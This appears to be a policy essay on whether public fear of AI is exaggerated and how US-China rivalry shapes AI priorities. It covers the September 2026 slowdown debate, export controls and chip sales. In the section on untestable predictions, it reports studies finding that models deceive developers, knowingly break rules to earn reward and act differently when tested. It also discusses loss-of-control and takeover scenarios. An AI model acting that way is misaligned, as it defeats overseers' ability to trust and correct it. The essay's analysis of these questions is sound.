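# Whether Public Concern About AI Is Overblown, and How Rivalry Between States Shapes AI Risk Priorities

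## Two claims about AI and rival states

People worry about artificial intelligence (AI) for many reasons, including lost jobs, rising electricity bills and machines that nobody can control. Many officials, investors and executives, most of them American, reply that the public worries too much and that the greater danger is letting China build the most capable AI first. Others think the fears are justified, or that competition between states is what makes AI dangerous. Governments take a side in this dispute, knowingly or not, whenever they decide whether to inspect new AI systems before release or which countries may buy the chips AI runs on.

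The disagreement became public in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that work on safety needed time to catch up with what the models could do. Anthropic's competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed. Reporters asked President Donald Trump about it the next day in Doonbeg, Ireland. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press dispatch, Trump allowed that "we can put guardrails" but blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". He said the United States was ahead of China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins."

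The dispute had been growing all summer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to build the means to pace AI development. Two Anthropic researchers then warned that AI could lead to human extinction, which intensified the American debate, according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that Trump had told reporters he had no concerns about extinction before Amodei's essay appeared.

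On 14 September Trump went further, in a phone call to Jensen Huang, who was speaking on stage in Los Angeles. Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the advanced chips used for AI. "The whole thing is a hoax," Trump told the audience over the speaker (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). Huang was more careful. He called predictions that AI could end the world "not grounded in science", but praised the courage of an Anthropic whistleblower and said that companies which felt out of control should pause. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026), Trump also described efforts to slow AI as politically motivated or a Chinese scheme. On that view, worry about AI is not only mistaken but also helps China.

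Trump's denial was much narrower than the public's fears about AI. He told Huang, "The robots will not be taking over," but the Associated Press report on his remarks in Ireland also described Americans of both parties alarmed about farmland, water supplies and the price of electricity near new data centers, the warehouses of computers that AI needs.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes how the White House banned two of Anthropic's frontier models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks in June 2026 because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The White House used export control law because it had no AI safety law to act under.

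Export controls are legal limits on selling certain goods to certain countries. In AI, they apply mainly to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of these chips, so a government that controls the supply may be able to slow a rival. One way around this limit is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This closes part of the gap without repeating all the work or buying all the chips that went into the stronger model.

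Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence, which some papers call ASI, is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Some strategists expect that the first state to build either will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could dominate every other state.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. It differs from misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm. A country can therefore lose control of an AI system that its own engineers built, even with no enemy involved.

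### Why neither claim implies the other

In his answer at Doonbeg, Trump made two claims. The first was that people fear AI more than the evidence warrants. The second was that falling behind another state would be worse than any harm AI itself may do.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 2 percent chance of causing some catastrophe and that most people put the chance at 20 percent. The public would then be overestimating the risk tenfold, but a 2 percent chance of catastrophe may still be worse than anything that would follow from coming second to China. Comparing the two risks requires knowing what China is trying to build, how much military power a better model confers and how long a lead lasts, none of which can be inferred from the fact that people exaggerate the danger of AI. Likewise, a government can regard defeat by a rival as the worst possible outcome and still think its citizens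 are right to be afraid of AI.

Politicians can easily join the two claims because of a third belief, seldom stated, that precautions slow development and that the lead depends on speed. If so, every needless precaution helps the rival. People who doubt this belief see less conflict between taking precautions and keeping the lead. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters the same week that he wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" and also wanted to keep the American edge over China. He called losing that edge a national security threat.

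The two claims are also in tension. In *The Race to What?*, a blog post published the day after Amodei's essay, Bauschard (2026) asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to override every other source of national strength. Bauschard aimed the question at Amodei, who takes loss of control seriously, but it is a stronger objection to people who do not, because the more powerful they say AI is when they discuss China, the less plausible it becomes that the same technology is harmless at home.

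Someone can dismiss machine takeover and still want to win the AI race without contradiction if they mean something more modest by winning. David Sacks, the investor who used to be Trump's AI czar, has defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, software and standards. But under that definition, falling behind looks like losing a major export industry, and the claim that national survival is at stake needs a separate argument.

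Taken separately, the claims allow four positions:

| | Falling behind a rival state is the larger danger | Falling behind is not the larger danger |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern is excessive | President Trump; David Sacks; the investor Marc Andreessen | Academics who doubt that AI can escape control, on grounds that have nothing to do with rivalry |
| Public concern has good grounds | President Biden and his senior advisers; Dario Amodei, who calls both dangers grave | Researchers who think a race to superintelligence is the worse danger, or that the race is partly a fiction |

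Sacks belongs in the top left corner because, as Garekar reported, he responded to Amodei's essay by alleging "regulatory capture", an attempt by established companies to secure rules that hold back newer rivals. Andreessen wrote, in an essay against AI safety regulation, that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China wins global dominance and the West does not. Huang fits less neatly. He shares the president's scorn for predictions of doom and speaks of an AI race, but Nvidia has called export controls "misguided". One would not expect that from a company that saw Chinese progress as the great danger, though Nvidia also has a commercial interest because it sells the chips.

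The top right corner gets little attention in Washington, though its logic is sound. In June 2026 Irish academics challenged the evidence for Anthropic's warnings about loss of control, and one from Trinity College Dublin called the warning a "clever marketing trick" (Brennan, 2026, *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as 'clever marketing trick'*). People can have such doubts without taking any position on China, so skeptics about AI takeover do not necessarily support the race.

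Joe Biden stated the bottom left position concisely in his farewell address of January 2025, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes. He said that without safeguards "AI could spawn new threats", and that America, not China, must lead its development. His advisers seem to have put the concern about China first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites an Axios article whose reporters found that Biden's officials worried about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but in private described every move as calculated to keep China from getting there first. Amodei wants both to slow down and to keep the American lead, but he does not plainly say which he would give up if he had to choose.

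The researchers in the bottom right corner are there for different reasons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear of being overtaken could set off an arms race, in which humanity could lose control of AI altogether. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on a role-playing exercise about the future of AI that a team of researchers had run for years. Though strongly committed to Western values, they had grown more accepting of China "winning", especially under an agreement that kept Western states autonomous, because they thought a Chinese win far better than a global catastrophe. Their view rests partly on how players behave when they act as governments, which is weak evidence of how real governments behave. Others doubt that there is much of a race to lose. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) holds that no race to AGI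 is yet under way, and *The three main doctrines* quotes an argument that the real contest is among companies, most of them American.

The table is too small to show a distinction that *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws between wanting to keep a general technological advantage over China, which it calls the dominant view in American politics, and wanting to race to superintelligence. A government could pursue the advantage without joining the race. Much of the argument about "winning" goes wrong because one person means better chips, weapons and exports, while the other thinks they mean racing to build a machine that nobody may be able to control.

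### How the claims came together

American fear of losing an AI race dates from 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history by a critic of the idea. That year China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology companies soon began citing Chinese competition to argue against regulation at home. In 2018 Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over users' data, warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

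In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US body led by former Google head Eric Schmidt, said China's "plans, resources and progress" should concern all Americans. It recommended increasing the Pentagon's AI spending fivefold and tightening export controls on chipmaking equipment.

The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Transformer names Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford, among the people whose work led to the controls. For officials like Matheny, fear of AI and fear of China led to the same conclusion, that if AGI might arrive soon and give its owner lasting dominance, the United States had to develop it before China did. By 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission was advising Congress to fund a program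 to acquire AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project.

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI oversight. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that startled American investors. Sacks took R1 as proof that Trump had been right to drop an order that "hamstrung" American companies without regard for whether China would do the same. Rivalry with China, which had supported a policy of restraint toward that country, was now also a reason for less restraint at home, a policy the administration set out that July in its AI Action Plan. Both parties wanted to beat China, and at a Senate hearing in May 2025 the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell each said so in almost the same words.

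The combination came under strain in 2026. An executive order in June made government review of companies' new models voluntary, and the White House banned two of Anthropic's models the same month. By September, the heads of several leading American developers were asking for a slower pace, and Trump was preparing to host Chinese President Xi Jinping, with AI likely to be on the agenda. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added proposed principles for legislation.

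Officials elsewhere make similar claims about rivals. China's 2017 plan treated leadership in AI as a national goal. Europe could fall behind both the United States and China. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI race was far from over and that global leadership was still open. The anxiety is older than ChatGPT. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) found that constant comparison among China, the United States and Europe had made the fear of inferiority an essential motive for AI research.

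## The argument that public worry about AI is excessive

Trump gave no argument for saying that people exaggerate the dangers of AI, but several writers had already argued for that view. They point to past panics, predictions that nobody can test, the way labor markets absorbed earlier machines, the motives of people who warn about AI, and the cures and growth that caution might delay. These arguments address different fears. The history of the power loom, for example, might reassure someone about jobs, but it isn't evidence about whether people will lose control of AI.

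### Past panics

Around 2023 James Lewis, who directed the technology program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the idea that AI threatens human existence "nonsense with no basis in fact". In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he places it in a series of panics that all proved wrong. The *New Republic* announced an age of famine in 1964, but obesity became the problem instead. In the early 1970s some writers thought the earth could not sustain 4 billion people, and it now has 8 billion. Lewis reasons that if confident predictions of catastrophe keep failing, the next one deserves little belief. Andreessen (2023) makes the same argument about technology in *Why AI Will Save the World*, saying that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet each set off a "moral panic", though he grants that a panic does not prove there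 is nothing to fear.

Lists like these contain only false alarms because their compilers leave out the warnings that came true. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, annotating Andreessen's essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted harm from a new technology, and why such people never appear in the Pessimists Archive, the collection of old panics that Andreessen recommends. Harmful technologies are easy to find. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who are themselves skeptical of AI doom, mention the terrorism that followed the invention of dynamite and the internet worms that did billions of dollars of damage.

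Lewis's own list includes a doubtful item. In 2019 a pundit predicted that a pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. Lewis counts this as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years. But the pandemic came within months of the warning, and anyone who had prepared for it would have been better off than someone who dismissed it. The 7 million figure also includes only deaths that countries reported. The World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

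Lewis concedes one exception, nuclear weapons, and says that governments have reduced that danger by dismantling warheads. By his account, then, precautions helped in the one case where the fear was justified. In a later essay, CSIS's *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*, he nevertheless calls the predictions of nuclear doom "emotionally satisfying but statistically wrong". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* draws the opposite lesson from the same decades of peace. It argues that states have become complacent, because deterrence that has worked so far is still almost certain to fail eventually. The lack of correct predictions of human extinction is also weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody would survive to record one. A long run of failed predictions of famine does provide some evidence about famine.

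The later essay also compares fear of AI with the fear of witches in the seventeenth century, which many learned people shared. This is a fair warning against believing experts merely because they are experts, but it gives no reason to think that the evidence about AI is as poor as the evidence about witches. Lewis concludes more carefully that "humans are bad at predicting technological futures", including the optimists who expected the internet to end war. This is a good argument for uncertainty, and it also counts against confident predictions of safety.

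### Predictions that nobody can test

Andreessen asks people who expect AI to kill everyone what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know the danger was close. He says they mostly reply that he cannot prove it won't happen. He also argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that evolution never shaped it to fight for survival, so it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. If he is right, precaution against AI takeover has no natural limit, and he notes that some of its advocates already talk of airstrikes on data centers.

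The political scientist James Fearon raises a milder doubt, asking how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that we cannot, by hypothesis, conceive of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. This example shows only that such a threat is possible. On likelihood, the paper quotes Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none.

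The toaster comparison is weaker because developers train AI systems to carry out increasingly complex strategies, which a system can do whether or not it is alive or has any experiences. A chess program, for example, can capture an opponent's queen without wanting to win in the way a person does.

Only the catastrophe itself could test the whole prediction, but researchers can test parts of it, such as whether models deceive their developers, knowingly break rules to earn a reward, or behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. The same paper cites studies and incident reports that found examples of all three. These examples answer Andreessen's question about what to look for, and the fear would be less plausible if nobody had found them, but they do not show that a superintelligence would seize control.

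Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes another way to discipline speculation. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks. Insurers have seen terrorist attacks, but nobody has seen an AI system permanently escape human control, so a price for that event would depend mostly on judgment. An insurer would still have to write that judgment down where others could dispute it.

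Andreessen does not apply his standard to his own forecasts. He expects AI to take people from "curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel" and to give every child an infinitely compassionate tutor, but he does not say what would falsify these predictions. Jacobs, who sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, complains that Andreessen describes AI as compassionate and patient when promising benefits but denies it those qualities when discussing the dangers.

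### Jobs

Fear of unemployment is easier to check against history, as Higgins (2026) does in *Don't Panic*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute. A century and a half ago most people worked on farms, and machines took over most of that work without causing mass unemployment. American carmakers cut their workforce from 1 million in 1979 to 770,000 in 1982, but it had recovered by 1998. Over the 1980s, US unemployment fell from 5.9 to 5.3 percent even though the working-age population grew by 21.5 million. Higgins also recalls that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Radiologists are still in demand, and Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly.

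Higgins thinks that resisting automation leads to job losses. German and Japanese carmakers automated sooner than Detroit's, and foreign makers' share of the American market rose from 21.2 to 26.1 percent in one year. By analogy, if the United States held AI back to protect workers, it might lose its lead across the whole economy.

Andreessen argues that employment recovers because a machine that makes production cheaper lowers prices, which leaves customers with money to spend on other things, and businesses hire people to make those things. He adds that wages rise too, because each worker produces more. He says people who expect machines to use up the available work commit what economists call the lump of labor fallacy, the assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do.

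This explanation assumes that people will be better or cheaper than machines at some of the new work. That was true of looms and tractors, which did a few tasks and left the rest to people, but it may not be true of AI. Bill Beach, a former head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, described AI to Higgins as "a new form of labor". Senator Bernie Sanders made the same objection, saying that a laid-off factory worker cannot learn to code if AI also takes the coding job. Suppose AI could do any office task for two dollars an hour. Demand might grow enormously, but no employer would pay a person much more than that for the same work. Andreessen predicts that if machines took over all existing jobs, prices would fall almost to zero and entrepreneurs would then hire "as many people and AI as they could", but he does not explain why they would still want the people.

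The historical record is also less reassuring for individual workers than for economists. Higgins cites research by James Bessen showing that weavers' wages stagnated for three decades before 1860 and then rose substantially. Higgins credits the rise to the power loom and dates its adoption to about 1860. But New England mills had used power looms since the 1810s, so wages stagnated after the machine arrived, and many weavers would have spent most of their working lives waiting for the benefit. American manufacturing produces more than it did in 1979 but employs 12.5 million people, down from 19.5 million. Lewis, who is sure that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, admits that moving people into new jobs will be hard and that the United States has distributed its gains poorly for 30 years. People can therefore reasonably fear losing their jobs to AI even if total employment never falls.

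### Who gains from alarm

Andreessen borrows a theory that economists developed from Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining society, and bootleggers profited from it by selling drink illegally. In the AI debate, his Baptists sincerely fear catastrophe, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source software. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. As an example, he says Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to deal with banks that were too big to fail, and the same banks are now much larger. "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel," he said on a podcast that Fortune (2023) quoted. Sacks used this theory when he accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture.

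Andreessen also suspects the motives of the Baptists. He argues that engineers who call their own work dangerous may be boasting of its importance, and that safety researchers are paid to worry about AI.

The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory predicts who will benefit from regulation, but it cannot show whether the danger is real. Andreessen himself says that bootleggers exploit the Baptists "even when the Baptists are right". If he is correct that regulation could create a cartel, legislators have a good reason to write rules that small companies can afford to follow, but they still need to find out whether AI is dangerous.

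People who reassure the public have interests too. Andreessen's venture capital firm, a16z, invests in AI start-ups and says it built a policy and political program to help new companies compete. Sacks is an investor, and Huang sells chips. Schneier on Security (2023), the blog of the security expert Bruce Schneier, described a debate whose factions all have motives, some commercial and some related to national security. Rejecting every claim made by someone with a financial interest would leave very few claims on either side.

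Self-interest could plausibly explain why the head of a large AI company would ask for licenses that only large companies could obtain. But it doesn't explain well why so many experts with no ties to the industry signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Andreessen answers that universities, think tanks and activist groups pay such people "to attack AI". Jacobs followed the link Andreessen gave as an example and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern. Dismissing warnings from people who are paid to study a danger would also exclude nearly everyone who knows the subject.

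### The cost of delay

Andreessen wrote in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that AI can save lives "if we let it", because medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together (quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, 2023). On this view, every year of delay kills people, and nobody notices because nobody can name the patients a missing drug would have saved. Lewis argues on economic grounds that rules addressing predicted harms deter small companies from entering a market. He blames European digital regulation since the 1990s for France and Germany growing at a quarter of the American and Chinese rate.

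The European comparison is weak evidence because France and China differ in many ways, and China regulates its internet companies heavily. Lewis also says that the European Union has no unicorns (private start-ups worth more than a billion dollars), but France's Mistral AI is one.

The medical argument is more serious, but it depends on the assumption that cures are delayed mainly by a shortage of capable AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, point out that AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. If trials are the main delay, holding back a frontier model for a few months would postpone few cures, and a government that wanted to save lives could do more by speeding up trials.

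How much delay is justified also depends on the size of the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would save 1 million lives a year, so a one-year delay would lose 1 million lives. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. The argument from forgone benefits therefore works only for people who already believe that the danger is negligible or that delay would not reduce it. Smaller dangers also matter. Analysts at RAND, an American policy research organization, write that the value of AI will depend on how much of the benefit remains after accounting for accidents, misuse and disruption to society.

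### Skeptics who want neither a race nor deregulation

Kapoor and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but doubt that it will remake society overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the basis for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, where "normal" covers even technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy. Each stage can move only so fast. A hospital, for example, has to buy a product, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators before a better model helps any patient. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large effects of AI to take decades. They think people can stay in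 control without drastic policies, and they regard superintelligence, as usually described, as an incoherent idea.

The 2026 essay sorts opinion by how seriously people take the potential of AI and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously, since they expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Some of the industry's harshest critics do the same, so they concentrate on slowing the technology down. Other people treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. The essay objects to this view too, citing people who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. It argues that institutions should reform so that society can both use AI and withstand it.

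Kapoor and Narayanan hold these views but do not tell governments to leave AI alone. They explain why in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that answers the journalist Derek Thompson. Slow diffusion protects workers because companies need years to reorganize, but criminals and terrorists can use a new capability without reorganizing. How much harm they do depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well everyone else has prepared.

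Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. To guard against cyberattacks, they would use AI to look for weaknesses in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, and pay experts who report flaws. To guard against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. They also support transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, and say that people who are more worried about AI agree with them on these measures. Most of this needs legislation, public money and cooperation among agencies. Higgins, by contrast, advises governments to address harms only as they arise, and only where the connection to AI is "indisputable".

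They do share Andreessen's distrust of sweeping controls. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of harm that has not happened, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They object most to nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. It worked fairly well for nuclear weapons because the enriched uranium a bomb needs is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and rivals can match the best models within months, so governments would have to keep adding restrictions, perhaps including a license for every new model. The US government tried something similar when it restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later dropped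 most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

The same reasoning makes a race look less worthwhile. If a rival can catch up within months, the first country to build a model leads only for those months. If the benefits come from diffusion, a country that uses AI well may gain more than the country that invented it. *AI as Normal Technology* accordingly discusses arms races as a risk of AI, along with accidents and misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan do not object to competition as such. They describe export controls on chips as a modest measure of the kind countries routinely take to keep a lead in innovation, but one that does little to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

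Other skeptics are more hostile to the race. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) calls "existential" risks speculative, and accuses AI developers of making AI less safe by using those risks, along with the pretense of an arms race, to discard safety standards that date from the nuclear age.

Thompson agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs but not about safety, because AI models develop abilities their makers did not foresee. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, goes further in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, which will end with models that can do the things Narayanan and Kapoor say AI cannot do. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously enough to test for it. They see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks whose results a computer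 can check and its progress on open-ended work such as research. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents had written. But those results apply only to the models tested, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the trials as models improve. Resilience would also take time to build, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has so far done little to build it.

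## The argument that falling behind is the larger danger

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, seems to take the dangers of AI seriously but thinks losing to China would be worse. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis et al., 2026) reports that in May 2026 he was privately alarmed at how slowly the administration was making AI policy. A month later he told the Economic Club of New York, "The biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us," and ranked that risk above safety and job losses (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

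Whether he is right depends on what a lead in AI gives the country that has one.

### From better AI to national power

According to this argument, a country with more capable AI can build better weapons, break into more computer systems and grow its economy faster than its rivals. Other countries then adopt its technology, along with its technical standards and perhaps some of its values. Its rivals want the same position and will not wait, so a country that holds back gives up power to one that does not.

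The conclusion depends on every step. Coming second does little harm if better models add little to a country's power, and restraint doesn't change the balance between the two countries if the rival would also hold back.

People who make this argument also disagree about what kind of power is at stake. Some mean military strength, others permanent dominance, and others a share of the world market.

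### Better weapons and cyber tools

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US body that reported in 2021, was mainly concerned with military strength. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work predicted that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort in future conflicts". They expected states, criminals and terrorists to use AI to launch cyberattacks and to turn commercial drones into smart weapons with AI software. They thought the United States could not defend itself against such attacks without using AI throughout its own forces. None of this requires AGI, so the military argument would hold even if AGI were never built.

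Schmidt and Work wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. They also worried that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. They suggested spending perhaps $35 billion to revive chipmaking in the United States. The full report, as quoted in ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*, called technological predominance the "backbone" of American economic and military power.

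NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of the report, says China has a reasonable chance of overtaking the United States within a decade. It still recommends only "targeted disentanglement" in sensitive sectors, rather than cutting China off, and calls for a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing about new technologies.

Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to armies and intelligence agencies, made the point about rivals more bluntly in a July 2023 *New York Times* essay. He wrote that "our adversaries will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about whether to develop military technology. Karp was answering engineers who refused to work on weapons and researchers who wanted a pause. He still wanted guardrails to stop AI programs from connecting themselves to power grids, defense networks or air traffic control.

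Recent wars give this version some support. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow the Russian advance. But Azerbaijan bought its best drones from Turkey and Israel. It won because it used a new weapon early and well, which a country can do without inventing it.

### Dominance for whoever reaches AGI first

The second version makes a much larger claim. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI until it fired him that April, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner (2024) expected AGI by about 2027. Companies would then run many copies of it to do AI research, which would produce superintelligence about a year later. Superintelligence would speed up every other science, including weapons research, and so give its owner "a decisive economic and military advantage".

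His example was the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with better sensors, guided bombs and stealth aircraft destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could create an equally large mismatch, because decades of ordinary progress would happen in that time.

The pace of progress matters so much to Aschenbrenner because the faster AI improves, the greater the advantage from the same lead time. Suppose a rival is six months behind. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. People who expect AI to improve itself rapidly therefore see danger in a gap that others would ignore. The calculation assumes that the rival cannot shorten the gap by copying, which is why Aschenbrenner devoted a chapter to guarding the laboratories.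 He predicted that without better security they would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission took up the same idea, asking Congress in its leading recommendation for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI projects its highest priority for supplies. The Manhattan Project analogy fits only this version of the argument, because that project aimed to build one weapon before an enemy did, whereas market competition has no end point and armies improve their equipment continually.

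### A world that runs on American technology

David Sacks, who wants the world to run on American technology, has measured victory by market share. If in five years most countries used Chinese models on chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, the United States would have lost by his definition, even if an American laboratory still had the most capable model in the world.

Vice President JD Vance set out much of this case at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He wanted American AI to remain the "gold standard" and the partner of choice for other countries, and he warned European governments that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that when a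 large established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

Vance also warned his audience about cheap technology from authoritarian states. He compared AI to surveillance cameras and 5G networks, which such states had subsidized and exported, and said that a country that bought them might be tying itself to a government that wanted to seize its information infrastructure. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration. In an interview that May, Vance acknowledged that AI had dangers but asked what would happen if America paused and China did not. He feared that Americans would come to depend on Chinese AI.

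His warning about infrastructure is the most concrete form of the claim that the leader sets the standards. A company that runs another country's networks may be able to spy on them or switch them off. Schmidt and Work claimed more broadly that competition in AI "is also a values competition", and pointed to China's use of AI for surveillance and repression. But exporting equipment doesn't reliably spread the seller's values. A government that wants to track dissidents can do it with American chips, unless the seller attaches conditions and enforces them.

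Having the best model also does not ensure that other countries will adopt it. A ministry in a poor country may prefer a free Chinese model that can do nine-tenths of what the best American model can. If so, American influence depends more on price and service than on staying a few months ahead.

### Why the three versions disagree about chips

The versions of this argument can sound alike in a speech, but they lead to different policies, most clearly on whether the United States should sell advanced chips to China.

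| What the holder fears | Selling advanced chips to China | Releasing American models for anyone to download |
|---|---|---|
| A rival with better weapons and cyber tools | Acceptable if the chips add little to Chinese military power | Dangerous if a model is good at cyberattacks |
| A rival that reaches AGI first | Unacceptable, because the chips could help to train AGI | Unacceptable for any model close to AGI |
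| A world that buys Chinese technology | Often desirable, because the sale keeps a customer from Huawei | Desirable, because free models attract users |

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 was much more powerful than the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. People who measure victory by market share would favor the decision because it brought in revenue and gave Chinese programmers a reason to keep writing software for American chips. Those who expect the first AGI to dominate the world would oppose it because the chips could help China build that AGI.

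The military version of this argument does not lead to a simple policy. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) listed among its unsolved problems how to preserve America's hardware advantage without seriously harming American chip companies that depend on foreign customers.

The case for selling depends on the doubtful assumption that Chinese buyers will keep relying on American chips. In 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 and promoted domestic chips. If China buys American chips only until its own are good enough, the United States will have helped China in the meantime and still lost the market.

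In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviews how the 2024 forecasts turned out and finds that commercial deals and looser export controls went against the security response Aschenbrenner had expected. American chip policy has therefore been closer to a market approach than to the one he expected. This suggests that the administration either disbelieved him or gave more weight to other interests, though it doesn't show that he was wrong about AGI.

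### Bessent's remarks in September 2026

American officials often use the language of one version of the argument to support the policy of another. Early in September 2026, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. Taken literally, this makes sense only if the winner gains lasting dominance, because many other things would still matter to a country that had lost an export market, or even its edge in conventional weapons.

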